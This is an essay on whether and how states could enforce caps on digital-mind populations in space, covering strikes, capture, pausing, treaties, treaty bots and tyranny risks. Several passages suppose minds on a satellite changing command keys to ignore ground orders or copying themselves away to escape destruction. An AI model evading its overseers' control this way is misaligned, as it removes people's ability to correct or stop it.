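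A nuclear explosion could disable a whole fleet, along with many uninvolved satellites. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon about 400 km above the Pacific. Radiation trapped by the Earth's magnetic field damaged several satellites over the following months, when only a couple of dozen were in orbit. Today the same explosion would endanger thousands. Forethought says it would clearly violate the Outer Space Treaty, but Article IV of the treaty bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit, which may not cover one on a missile that goes straight up. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 explicitly forbids nuclear explosions in space, but China never joined it.

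### Taking control from the ground

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers broke into the ground network of a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. Western governments blamed Russia. The hackers sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe, and German wind-farm operators lost remote contact with thousands of turbines, but the satellite was unharmed.

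The Viasat attack shows that an attacker can stop a satellite service without touching anything in space, but the attackers didn't seize a satellite. An orbital data centre also has a control centre on the ground, and whoever holds its passwords and encryption keys might be able to order the computers to save their work and shut down. The government of the country where the control centre stands could send the police with a court order instead of hacking in.

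Taking control of the satellite by sending it commands would be the least harmful way to use force against an ordinary company. It would work less well if the minds ran their own satellite, because they could change the command keys and ignore orders from the ground. A foreign government that broke in would have to know the system well, since a wrong command could turn off the cooling pumps and ruin the hardware within minutes.

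### Months of warning in deep space

None of the missiles tested so far could reach deep space, so a government would need to send a spacecraft. NASA has shown that a spacecraft can hit a small target there. Its DART probe struck Dimorphos, an asteroid's moon about 160 metres wide, in September 2022 after a ten-month flight. Dimorphos was then about 11 million km from the Earth, and a trip to a computer on the far side of the Earth's orbit could take longer.

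If someone told the minds on board about the launch, or they watched for it themselves, they would have ten months to prepare, which is more than 800 subjective years at 1,000 times human speed. They could try to move out of the way, but a gigawatt computer might weigh 10,000 tonnes and would need far more fuel to change course than the small spacecraft chasing it. Sending copies of themselves to another computer would probably be more effective, if one were available.

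Debris would matter much less in deep space than in low orbit, because the pieces would spread out around the Sun with almost nothing nearby to hit. A government might therefore hesitate less to destroy a computer there, at least if it thought the computer held no digital minds.

### The law on attacking another state's satellite

The UN Charter's ban on the use of force between states also covers their satellites. The Federation of American Scientists says that a missile attack on another state's satellite would clearly be a use of force. According to the Philippine space agency, PhilSA, the Philippines reaffirmed at the UN session in July 2026 that the ban applies in space, as does the Outer Space Treaty's duty of due regard for other states.

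The UN Charter's ban on force has two main exceptions. One is self-defence against an armed attack. Running too many copies of a mind isn't an armed attack, even if it breaks a treaty. The case for self-defence would be stronger if the minds were guiding missiles or carrying out cyberattacks that killed people.

The UN Security Council can also authorise force against a threat to international peace. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto such a decision, and the biggest planned fleets of orbital computers are American and Chinese. The council would therefore be most likely to act against an owner that none of these five countries would protect.

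A state can respond to a broken treaty with countermeasures, such as suspending its own obligations to the offender, but these may not include force. Some lawyers believe governments may use force without the Security Council's approval to stop atrocities such as genocide. Most states reject that view, and nobody has settled whether crimes against digital minds would count as such atrocities.

A data centre that served an army could become a lawful target during a war. CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* notes that commercial satellites already play such a large part in conflicts that people have begun to ask whether they are legitimate targets. An attacker would still have to weigh the military gain against the expected harm to civilians. The law of war doesn't address whether a mind running as software can be a civilian, so military lawyers might disagree about whether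 a strike would cause four million deaths or only property damage.

### Disabling one's own satellite

A state has much more freedom with a satellite on its own register. No treaty specifically forbids it from destroying the satellite, though it must still show due regard for others and may have to pay for damage from the debris.

A state's own constitution may restrict it more. In the United States, the government would probably need a legal basis to shut down a company's computer and might owe the company compensation. If the law recognised the minds as persons, they could claim a right to life and to a fair hearing before anyone deleted them.

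The state of registry could also ask another state to disable the satellite, since international law generally allows one state to act against another's property if the owner's government gives valid consent. A small country with a cap but no anti-satellite missiles could invite the United States or China to do it. It might prefer to ask for capture, to avoid sharing the blame for debris from a strike.

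Unregistered computers are harder to deal with. At sea, a warship may stop and board a ship that has no nationality, but space law has no such rule. A government might also attack a silent satellite on the assumption that it belonged to nobody, then find out that it was a rival's military computer.

### If the minds matter

A one-gigawatt data centre could run about 4.2 million minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, slightly more than the population of Los Angeles. If those minds mattered morally as much as humans, destroying the data centre would be among the worst mass killings in history, though the attacker might not know whether the data centre was running any minds.

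Whether such an attack could be justified depends partly on the purpose of the cap. Killing four million people to stop them from outvoting humans would be grotesque when a government could refuse to count their ballots. Killing minds to save them from misery is only slightly easier to defend. Even if death is better than endless torture, the victims haven't agreed to it, and a rescuer should first try to cut off the torturer's access. The case for an attack would be strongest if the minds on the computer were about to kill a great many people on the ground.

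Even then, most of the minds on board might be innocent. They didn't choose to be created, and copies of a lawyer drafting contracts might know nothing about what the owner was doing on the next processor. Germany faced a similar question after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it passed a law allowing its air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. Its Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2006, holding that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground, even if the passengers are likely to die soon anyway. Many philosophers would disagree when far more people would be saved than killed, but the ruling shows that a democracy might forbid its own forces to attack an inhabited computer.

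An owner could exploit this by using the minds as hostages, and could easily create more of them. Running each mind a thousand times slower would let the owner run a thousand times as many on the same processors, if there was enough memory. An attack would then be a thousand times worse if each death matters equally. But if killing is bad because the victims lose the experiences they would have had, the slower minds would lose no more in total than the original population over the same period.

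Backups could make an attack less terrible. If every mind had a copy archived on Earth, somebody could restart it, and it would lose only what had happened since the copy was made. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would lose almost three subjective years if its backup were a day old. Hanson expects ems to see the end of a copy that split off a few hours ago as more like forgetting an afternoon than dying. Others may feel that the archived copy is somebody else. A hostile owner might also have kept no backups, or claim to have none.

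### Pausing, copying out and capture

A population cap limits only the copies that are running, so a government could enforce it without killing anyone. It could force the computer to save each mind to permanent storage and stop. The government could then run the minds in turn. If a community had ten times the permitted number, each mind could run one day in ten.

The pause would have to be orderly, because cutting the power suddenly could erase whatever was in the fast memory, including recent experiences and possibly whole minds. A pause that nobody intended to end would also be hard to distinguish from death. Until the minds were restarted, somebody would have to look after the files, because a dead satellite in a low enough orbit soon falls back to Earth.

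Another solution would be to copy the minds out first. A model shared by several AI minds could take minutes to send from low orbit, not counting the data specific to each mind. A hundred one-petabyte emulations, however, would take almost a year over the laser link in Turyshev's example. In 2024 NASA's Psyche spacecraft sent data by laser at 25 megabits per second from 226 million km away. At that rate, a single emulation would take about ten years to send.

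A government could instead try to bring back the hardware. In 1984 astronauts on the Space Shuttle caught two stranded communications satellites and returned them to Earth. A two-tonne satellite would be light enough for a Starship to carry, although someone would have to fold or cut off its 70-metre span of panels. The owners of the 1984 satellites consented to the retrieval, but an owner who objected could threaten to delete every mind on board as soon as the spacecraft came near, and the government would then face a hostage negotiation.

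### Would anyone believe the threat?

An owner who is sure that a government will never kill millions of minds has little reason to fear its missiles, but a threat can work even when an attack is unlikely. A 1% chance of losing a $35 billion data centre is an expected loss of $350 million, enough to worry most companies. The same risk might deter a community of minds even more, since their lives would be at stake. But if the government backed down once, other owners might take its later threats less seriously.

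A threat to destroy digital minds would be least believable from a government that adopted a cap to protect them, because it would already have declared that their lives matter. A government that regarded them as mere software could make the threat credibly, which gives governments an incentive to deny that the minds have any moral status, or at least to avoid investigating the question.

A machine that attacked automatically would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could kill a whole population. It would be safer to threaten something the government would be willing to do, such as pausing the computer, seizing the owner's money or putting the owner in prison.

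Force would be easiest to justify before any minds were on board. A government could disable an empty satellite without killing anyone, and the owner would know that. This opportunity might end within minutes of the satellite starting work, and each copy that started running afterwards would make an attack harder to justify.

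## Would off-world computing defeat a cap, and should the cap reach that far?

Computers beyond Earth's control could defeat a cap meant to protect digital minds from abuse or to stop one group from overpowering everyone else. They would do much less damage to a cap that protects elections or welfare budgets, because governments on Earth decide who votes and who receives benefits. There is therefore a good case for extending rules against abuse into space, and a weaker one for limiting how many minds live there. Some writers fear that a government strong enough to enforce either rule would be more dangerous than the minds.

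### The argument that a cap would fail

Bostrom and Shulman think that the overwhelming majority of future resources and population, even within the solar system, lie in space. A society with access to them could quickly grow until societies without it were powerless in a conflict. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse warn of a race to seize those resources. Applied to a cap, their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

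1. Some owners will be able to run computers in space that no government with a cap can control.
2. Some of those owners will run more minds than the cap allows.
3. Their populations, and the industry that supports them, will outgrow everything on Earth.
4. A huge population in space would cause the harms that justified the cap.
5. Therefore, a cap that stopped at Earth would fail.

The conclusion depends most on premise 4, since a large population that harmed nobody would give Earth little reason to object.

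Premise 1 is mostly false today, because an operator needs chips, a rocket and a licence from a willing government. A country that refused to adopt the cap could grant that licence, but companies could also build data centres on its soil. Forethought suggests that AI developers might exploit unclear jurisdiction in orbit, but they would have much the same freedom in a lenient country on Earth. Space would offer a distinct way around the cap once nearly every country had adopted it, or once factories in space could make chips.

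Premise 2 depends on owners in space wanting digital minds. Hanson expects most fast minds to stay in cities on Earth, and a company mining asteroids might need only machines that feel nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if legal protections for digital beings slow growth, countries without them will get ahead, and more conscientious countries may lower their standards to keep up. This competition makes abuse more likely where digital minds are useful, but it favours whatever grows fastest, which may not have experiences at all.

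Premise 3 starts from how little sunlight the Earth receives. *Space governance*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts it at less than a billionth of the Sun's output. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that capturing a thousandth of the Sun's output, and turning a tenth of the captured energy into useful work, would give humanity more than a billion times the energy it uses now. They compare this gain to Russia's expansion between the mid-1500s and 1900, when its territory grew 50-fold, partly thanks to better weapons. Russia remains powerful largely because of that land. In space, an owner could gain a much larger advantage without attacking anyone.

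An early lead might also widen. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy model in which growth keeps accelerating, so that the size of an economy at time t is

E = e^(t²).

A society that is one unit of time ahead of another is then larger by a factor of

R = e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1),

which is about 20 when t = 1 and about 150 when t = 2. Under ordinary exponential growth, the leader would stay ahead by the same factor.

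The model shows only what could happen, and Earth still has plenty of room for growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could increase the world's energy use 100-fold. That would be roughly 2,000 terawatts, enough to run eight trillion minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each on today's chips, or about a thousand for every human. A country without a cap could therefore overwhelm its neighbours before anyone had built much in space.

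Countries with a cap could expand into space too. A limit on copies of digital minds doesn't limit solar panels or robots, so these countries would fall behind only if growth depended on digital minds rather than machines without experiences.

### Which harms would reach Earth?

Distant minds would not threaten elections on Earth unless they could vote in them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a state might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, partly to remove the incentive to make them. A state could do this without knowing how many copies existed in deep space. Distant minds could still gain political power over Earth if Earth and its colonies formed a federation with representation by population. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per mind, computers drawing about 1,900 gigawatts could run as many minds as there are humans. The founders could avoid this problem by giving each world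 a fixed number of seats, but they would have to do so before the colonies grew.

Likewise, a state that pays safety-net benefits only to its residents owes none to minds near Jupiter, however many there are. It would face a harder choice if their computer were failing and they asked to send themselves to Earth, because admitting them might exceed the cap and refusing might let them die.

Wages are more vulnerable to off-world computing, because a digital lawyer in orbit can draft contracts for clients on Earth. A country could prevent much of the damage by banning imports of such work, but its consumers would then pay more, and its companies would have to compete with foreign ones that used the cheaper labour.

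If the cap is meant to protect the copies, distance doesn't reduce the problem, because a tortured mind suffers as much beyond Mars as in Nevada, and nobody is likely to reach it quickly. A cap that applied only on Earth might make things worse by driving the cruellest owners to places inspectors couldn't reach.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn of blackmail. Somebody could threaten to create digital beings and make them suffer unless a government that cared about them gave in. An owner in deep space could make that threat with little fear of arrest. Ignoring the threat might mean abandoning millions of victims, but giving in would encourage others to try it.

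However, concern for the copies doesn't support limiting their number if their lives are good. Bostrom and Shulman want superintelligent digital minds to exist and thrive. On the view that more good lives make the world better, a cap that kept a billion happy minds from existing beyond Mars would cause a serious loss, with no obvious benefit to anyone on Earth. Rules about how owners treat minds would protect those at risk of mistreatment without preventing good lives.

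Security gives Earth the best selfish reason to care about distant populations. Bostrom and Shulman think a race to become overwhelmingly strong is more likely than an immediate attack with heavy losses. The winner can then coerce the other side with little loss to itself. A population in space would have an advantage in this race, because rivals on Earth trying to catch up would first have to lift equipment out of Earth's gravity.

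Conquest could also become more profitable. Killing a country's people destroys most of what it produces, but Bostrom and Shulman note that an attacker who replaced a population of digital minds could keep the hardware and its output. Fast minds might also fight more often, as the Econlib critique of Hanson warned. At one war per subjective century, a population running at 1,000 times human speed would start a war about every five weeks. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that humans would need an extremely stable peace to live out a normal lifespan.

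A powerful population in space might have little use for Earth, which has only a tiny share of the solar system's resources. It might still attack if it saw Earth as a threat, and trying to impose a cap by force would make Earth look like one. The number of minds is also a poor measure of danger, since a thousand minds with a vast robotic industry could threaten Earth more than a trillion living quietly in simulations. For security, a limit on weapons or industrial capacity would make more sense than a limit on copies.

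### New treaties

Bostrom and Shulman want to add to the Outer Space Treaty to make states less likely to fight over resources or develop unsafe AI in pursuit of them. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists ways to do this, from banning the use of certain resources to requiring other countries to approve large claims. States could write the rules now but bring them into force later, for example once the space economy reached 1% of Earth's.

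That delay might make it easier for governments to sign, since they would give up nothing at first. 80,000 Hours similarly expects states to bargain less hard over benefits far in the future. But a trigger of 1% could leave very little time. If the space economy doubled every month, it would grow from 1% of Earth's present economy to more than 100% in seven months. Governments would need to agree on who measures the space economy, and to have the inspectors and penalties ready before the trigger.

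The Moon Agreement is a discouraging precedent because the major space powers never joined. In 2015 the United States recognised its citizens' property rights in space resources, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates later passed similar laws to attract companies. A government that wanted a treaty now would have to persuade these countries to limit those rights.

More modest agreements might be possible sooner. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wants states to settle the wartime legal status of orbital data centres before anyone deploys them. It also wants operators to publish details such as how many satellites they have, how well those satellites can manoeuvre and which ground stations they depend on. This would help other governments find the computers, but not learn what was running on them.

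### Sharing out space in advance

Another approach is to agree on shares before anyone knows who will win the race. Bostrom and Shulman compare three ways of dividing resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that could gain far more welfare from them. Humans could get everything, nothing, or 0.01%. If all that matters is total welfare, giving humans 0.01% would be 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. It might also be at least 90% as good for ordinary humans as keeping everything, because even that share would make them extremely rich.

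Bostrom and Shulman suggest, as one possible minimum, giving everybody a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. A quadrillionth of the Sun's output alone is about 380 gigawatts, enough to run 1.6 billion minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. Bostrom and Shulman also think there is a weaker case for giving existing humanity about 10% of everything.

Such an agreement would need a fixed list of claimants, because if every new copy received a share, owners would race to make copies instead of racing to seize asteroids. But a fixed list would give new copies nothing, and trillions of minds might then depend entirely on the owners of the first shares. The agreement also would not stop someone from using a legitimate share to run an enormous number of miserable minds.

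Enforcement would be hardest against the winner. A country that expected to dominate might refuse to sign, or sign and later break its promise. Forethought argues, in the context of AI, that a leading country should prefer 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of all of it. That is a good reason to sign before the race, but a country that has clearly won no longer needs insurance against losing.

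### A pause on settlement

States could also delay large-scale settlement while they work out better rules. 80,000 Hours cites an argument by Bostrom that speed matters much less than avoiding disaster. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay would last years or decades, so a pause would waste only a tiny fraction of what humanity could eventually use.

A pause would work only if every country able to send a factory into space supported it. Forethought is fairly optimistic about agreements to slow industrial growth on Earth, since power stations take time to build and rivals can see them, so other countries could respond if one cheated. But in space, somebody might start with a small factory that looked like an ordinary mining project. If it and its copies could each make another copy every month, there would be about 4,000 factories within a year.

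The agreement would also have to define "settlement". A rule against permanent colonies might not cover Starmind, whose satellites would stay in low orbit and wear out after a few years. A broader rule that did cover it would halt a business that the American government has just approved.

### Enforcement minds on every mission

Governments could instead allow missions but put a treaty bot on each one. Bostrom and Shulman expect many treaty bots would need at least human-level intelligence, because they would have to interpret an agreement, not just measure something simple. A bot sent to enforce a cap would count the minds, watch for abuse and shut down part of the computer if the owner broke the rules.

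A bot that could only report violations would be of little use far from Earth, so it would need control over the power supply and the factories. Every new factory would need its own copy of the bot, because settlers who built even one without it could expand from there. The bot might also be a digital mind with interests of its own, and Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it.

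MacAskill and Moorhouse warn of a different danger, that reliable treaty bots could enforce an agreement indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret it. Bostrom and Shulman note that exact copies of a loyal mind could protect minority rights but could also preserve a tyranny.

As a partial safeguard, 80,000 Hours mentions requiring uncrewed missions to have some way of responding to messages from Earth after launch. Humanity could then send new instructions if it decided that a settlement should change course. But hackers or a future dictator could use the same channel to take over the settlement. Leaving out the channel would prevent this, but then nobody could correct a bot's mistakes. Requiring several governments to sign each change would reduce the risk of a takeover, although any one of them could then block a necessary correction.

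### Deudney's case for staying home

The political scientist Daniel Deudney agrees that expansion is dangerous but doubts that institutions could make it safe. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that space colonies would severely threaten humanity because they might fight each other or Earth and could turn asteroids into weapons. According to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, he also thinks colonies could develop dangerous AI where Earth couldn't stop them. He supports space activity that helps protect the Earth, as Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* stresses, but wants humanity to put off colonisation for at least several centuries.

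Deudney also worries that expansion into space could make government on Earth less free. According to Crawford's *Brightening the Skies* (2022), Deudney thinks humanity may need a world government to prevent nuclear war and other disasters, and that such a government could stay fairly free if it had no outside enemies. Independent colonies would be rivals, and it might become totalitarian to defend itself against them. An Earth that tried to impose a cap on a growing population in deep space would face such rivals, and would have a permanent reason to build weapons and watch its own citizens for smugglers.

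But keeping everyone on Earth could require similar powers. According to the summary of Deudney's book, he doesn't sufficiently address the coercion this would take and says little about digital people, who would be much harder to keep on Earth because they could travel as data. A review, *Dark Skies* (2023), finds little support for his prediction that his policies would work better than his opponents', though the reviewer is one of those opponents.

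Crawford proposes a federation that covers every colony from its founding, with a central government limited to matters the colonies cannot handle alone. He points out that the United States added 37 states to the original 13 without any of them becoming totalitarian. He concedes that the system did not prevent a civil war over slavery, which is an uncomfortable precedent for a union that might disagree about whether digital minds are property.

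Crawford also argues that the solar system is not too big for a federation, because a message takes about five hours to reach Pluto, while one from New Hampshire to Georgia in 1787 might have taken weeks. This argument works for humans, but to minds running at 1,000 times human speed, five hours would feel like about seven months, so they would be more isolated than Americans were in 1787.

### Cockell on tyranny

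The astrobiologist Charles Cockell is more concerned about tyranny inside the colonies. *Liberty and the Limits to the Extraterrestrial State* (2009) argues that lethal surroundings push people towards collective control, since one mistake could kill everyone. In *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty*, he adds that people who depend on each other to survive are easy to control. *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* also attributes tyranny partly to the vast distances, which encourage isolation.

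Digital minds would not need air, but they would depend even more on whoever ran their computer. The operator could pause them, alter their memories or replace them with more obedient versions. This strengthens the case for outside inspection. But Cockell also warns that the laws and institutions needed to protect freedom in space could become despotic. An inspector who could read every mind and cut off its power would be an example.

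In a post published by Zeringue (2022), Cockell recommends assuming that tyranny will emerge and building checks and balances against it, though he doesn't think it is inevitable. He wants many competing institutions. For a cap, one body might inspect a computer, another might judge disputes and a third might carry out the judgment, with none able to delete a mind alone.

### A right to leave

Some people want to settle space to escape governments on Earth. Crawford reports that the engineer Robert Zubrin argues tyrannies would not flourish in space because settlers would "vote with their feet" and choose free colonies. Crawford replies that most immigrants to the United States were moving to a country that already had a working government. In the same discussion, Cockell raised the possibility that tyrannical states on Earth would found their own colonies, whose residents might never have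 had a choice.

A digital mind could leave very quickly by sending itself to another computer, but only if its current host would transmit it and another would run it. A tyrant could refuse to transmit it, and under a universal cap every other computer might be full. A right to leave would therefore require guaranteed room somewhere, perhaps on computers that governments kept partly empty for refugees.

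A right to leave need not conflict with a cap. If a mind moves and the original stops running, the number of copies stays the same. If the original keeps running, the mind has reproduced, and the cap can apply. Who is leaving also matters. An owner who flies a computer full of captive minds into deep space is using the owner's freedom to destroy theirs. A government that believed in a right to leave could let willing minds go and still stop that owner, provided it could ask the minds in private what they wanted.

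### Rules that expire

Nobody yet knows what digital minds would want or which systems would count as minds, so any rules made now could be badly wrong. 80,000 Hours warns that later events might undo early rules, wasting the effort, or that the rules might last and keep out better ones. Bostrom and Shulman warn especially against permanent changes that remove the will to reverse them. A treaty that required designers to make every mind approve of the cap would be a clear example, because the minds under it would never ask to have it lifted.

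States could adopt a temporary cap, with stronger protection against abuse than against growth, and revise it as they learned more. Forethought recommends laws that end unless legislators renew them, and Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, began under interim agreements, which made other countries more willing to join an American-led project. Its members started negotiating permanent terms after five years and brought them into force four years later.

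Lawmakers would have to decide whether a cap should expire after a period of calendar time or of the digital minds' subjective time. Forethought suggests that a law could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a number of calendar years. For minds running at 1,000 times human speed, a cap that lasted 20 calendar years would last 20,000 subjective years. A cap that lasted 20 subjective years would expire in about a week, before most human legislatures could debate its renewal.
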